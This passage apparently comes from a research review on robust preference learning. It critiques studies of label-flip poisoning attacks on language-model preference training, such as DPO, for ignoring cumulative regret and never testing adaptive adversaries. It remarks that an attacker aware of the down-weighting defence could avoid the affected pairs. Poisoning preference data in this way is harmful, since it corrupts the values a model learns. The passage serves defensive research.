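None of these studies measures cumulative regret during online learning. The experiments on language models mostly use fixed datasets and evaluate the model after training. The robot simulations of Bukharin and colleagues collect new comparisons as the policy changes, but the main results give the return of the best policy found during the run. A policy that reaches 94% after performing poorly for a long time therefore gets the same result as one that reaches it quickly, although its regret is much higher.

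None of these experiments tests an adversary who adapts to the learner. In the robot simulations, the flips follow a fixed rule that depends on the true rewards but not on the learner's estimates. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the attacker selects the targeted flips before training and uses the same set against every defence. An attacker who knew about the down-weighting could have avoided the affected pairs.

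Di and colleagues' simulations of RCDB, the dueling-bandit algorithm with uncertainty weighting, recorded regret round by round, but with five known features. To test the linear penalty on a language model, researchers would have to run the whole loop with several corruption budgets and let the adversary see each pair before deciding whether to flip its label. They would also need a trusted measure of quality for every answer shown during training, including bad ones that the final model no longer produces.
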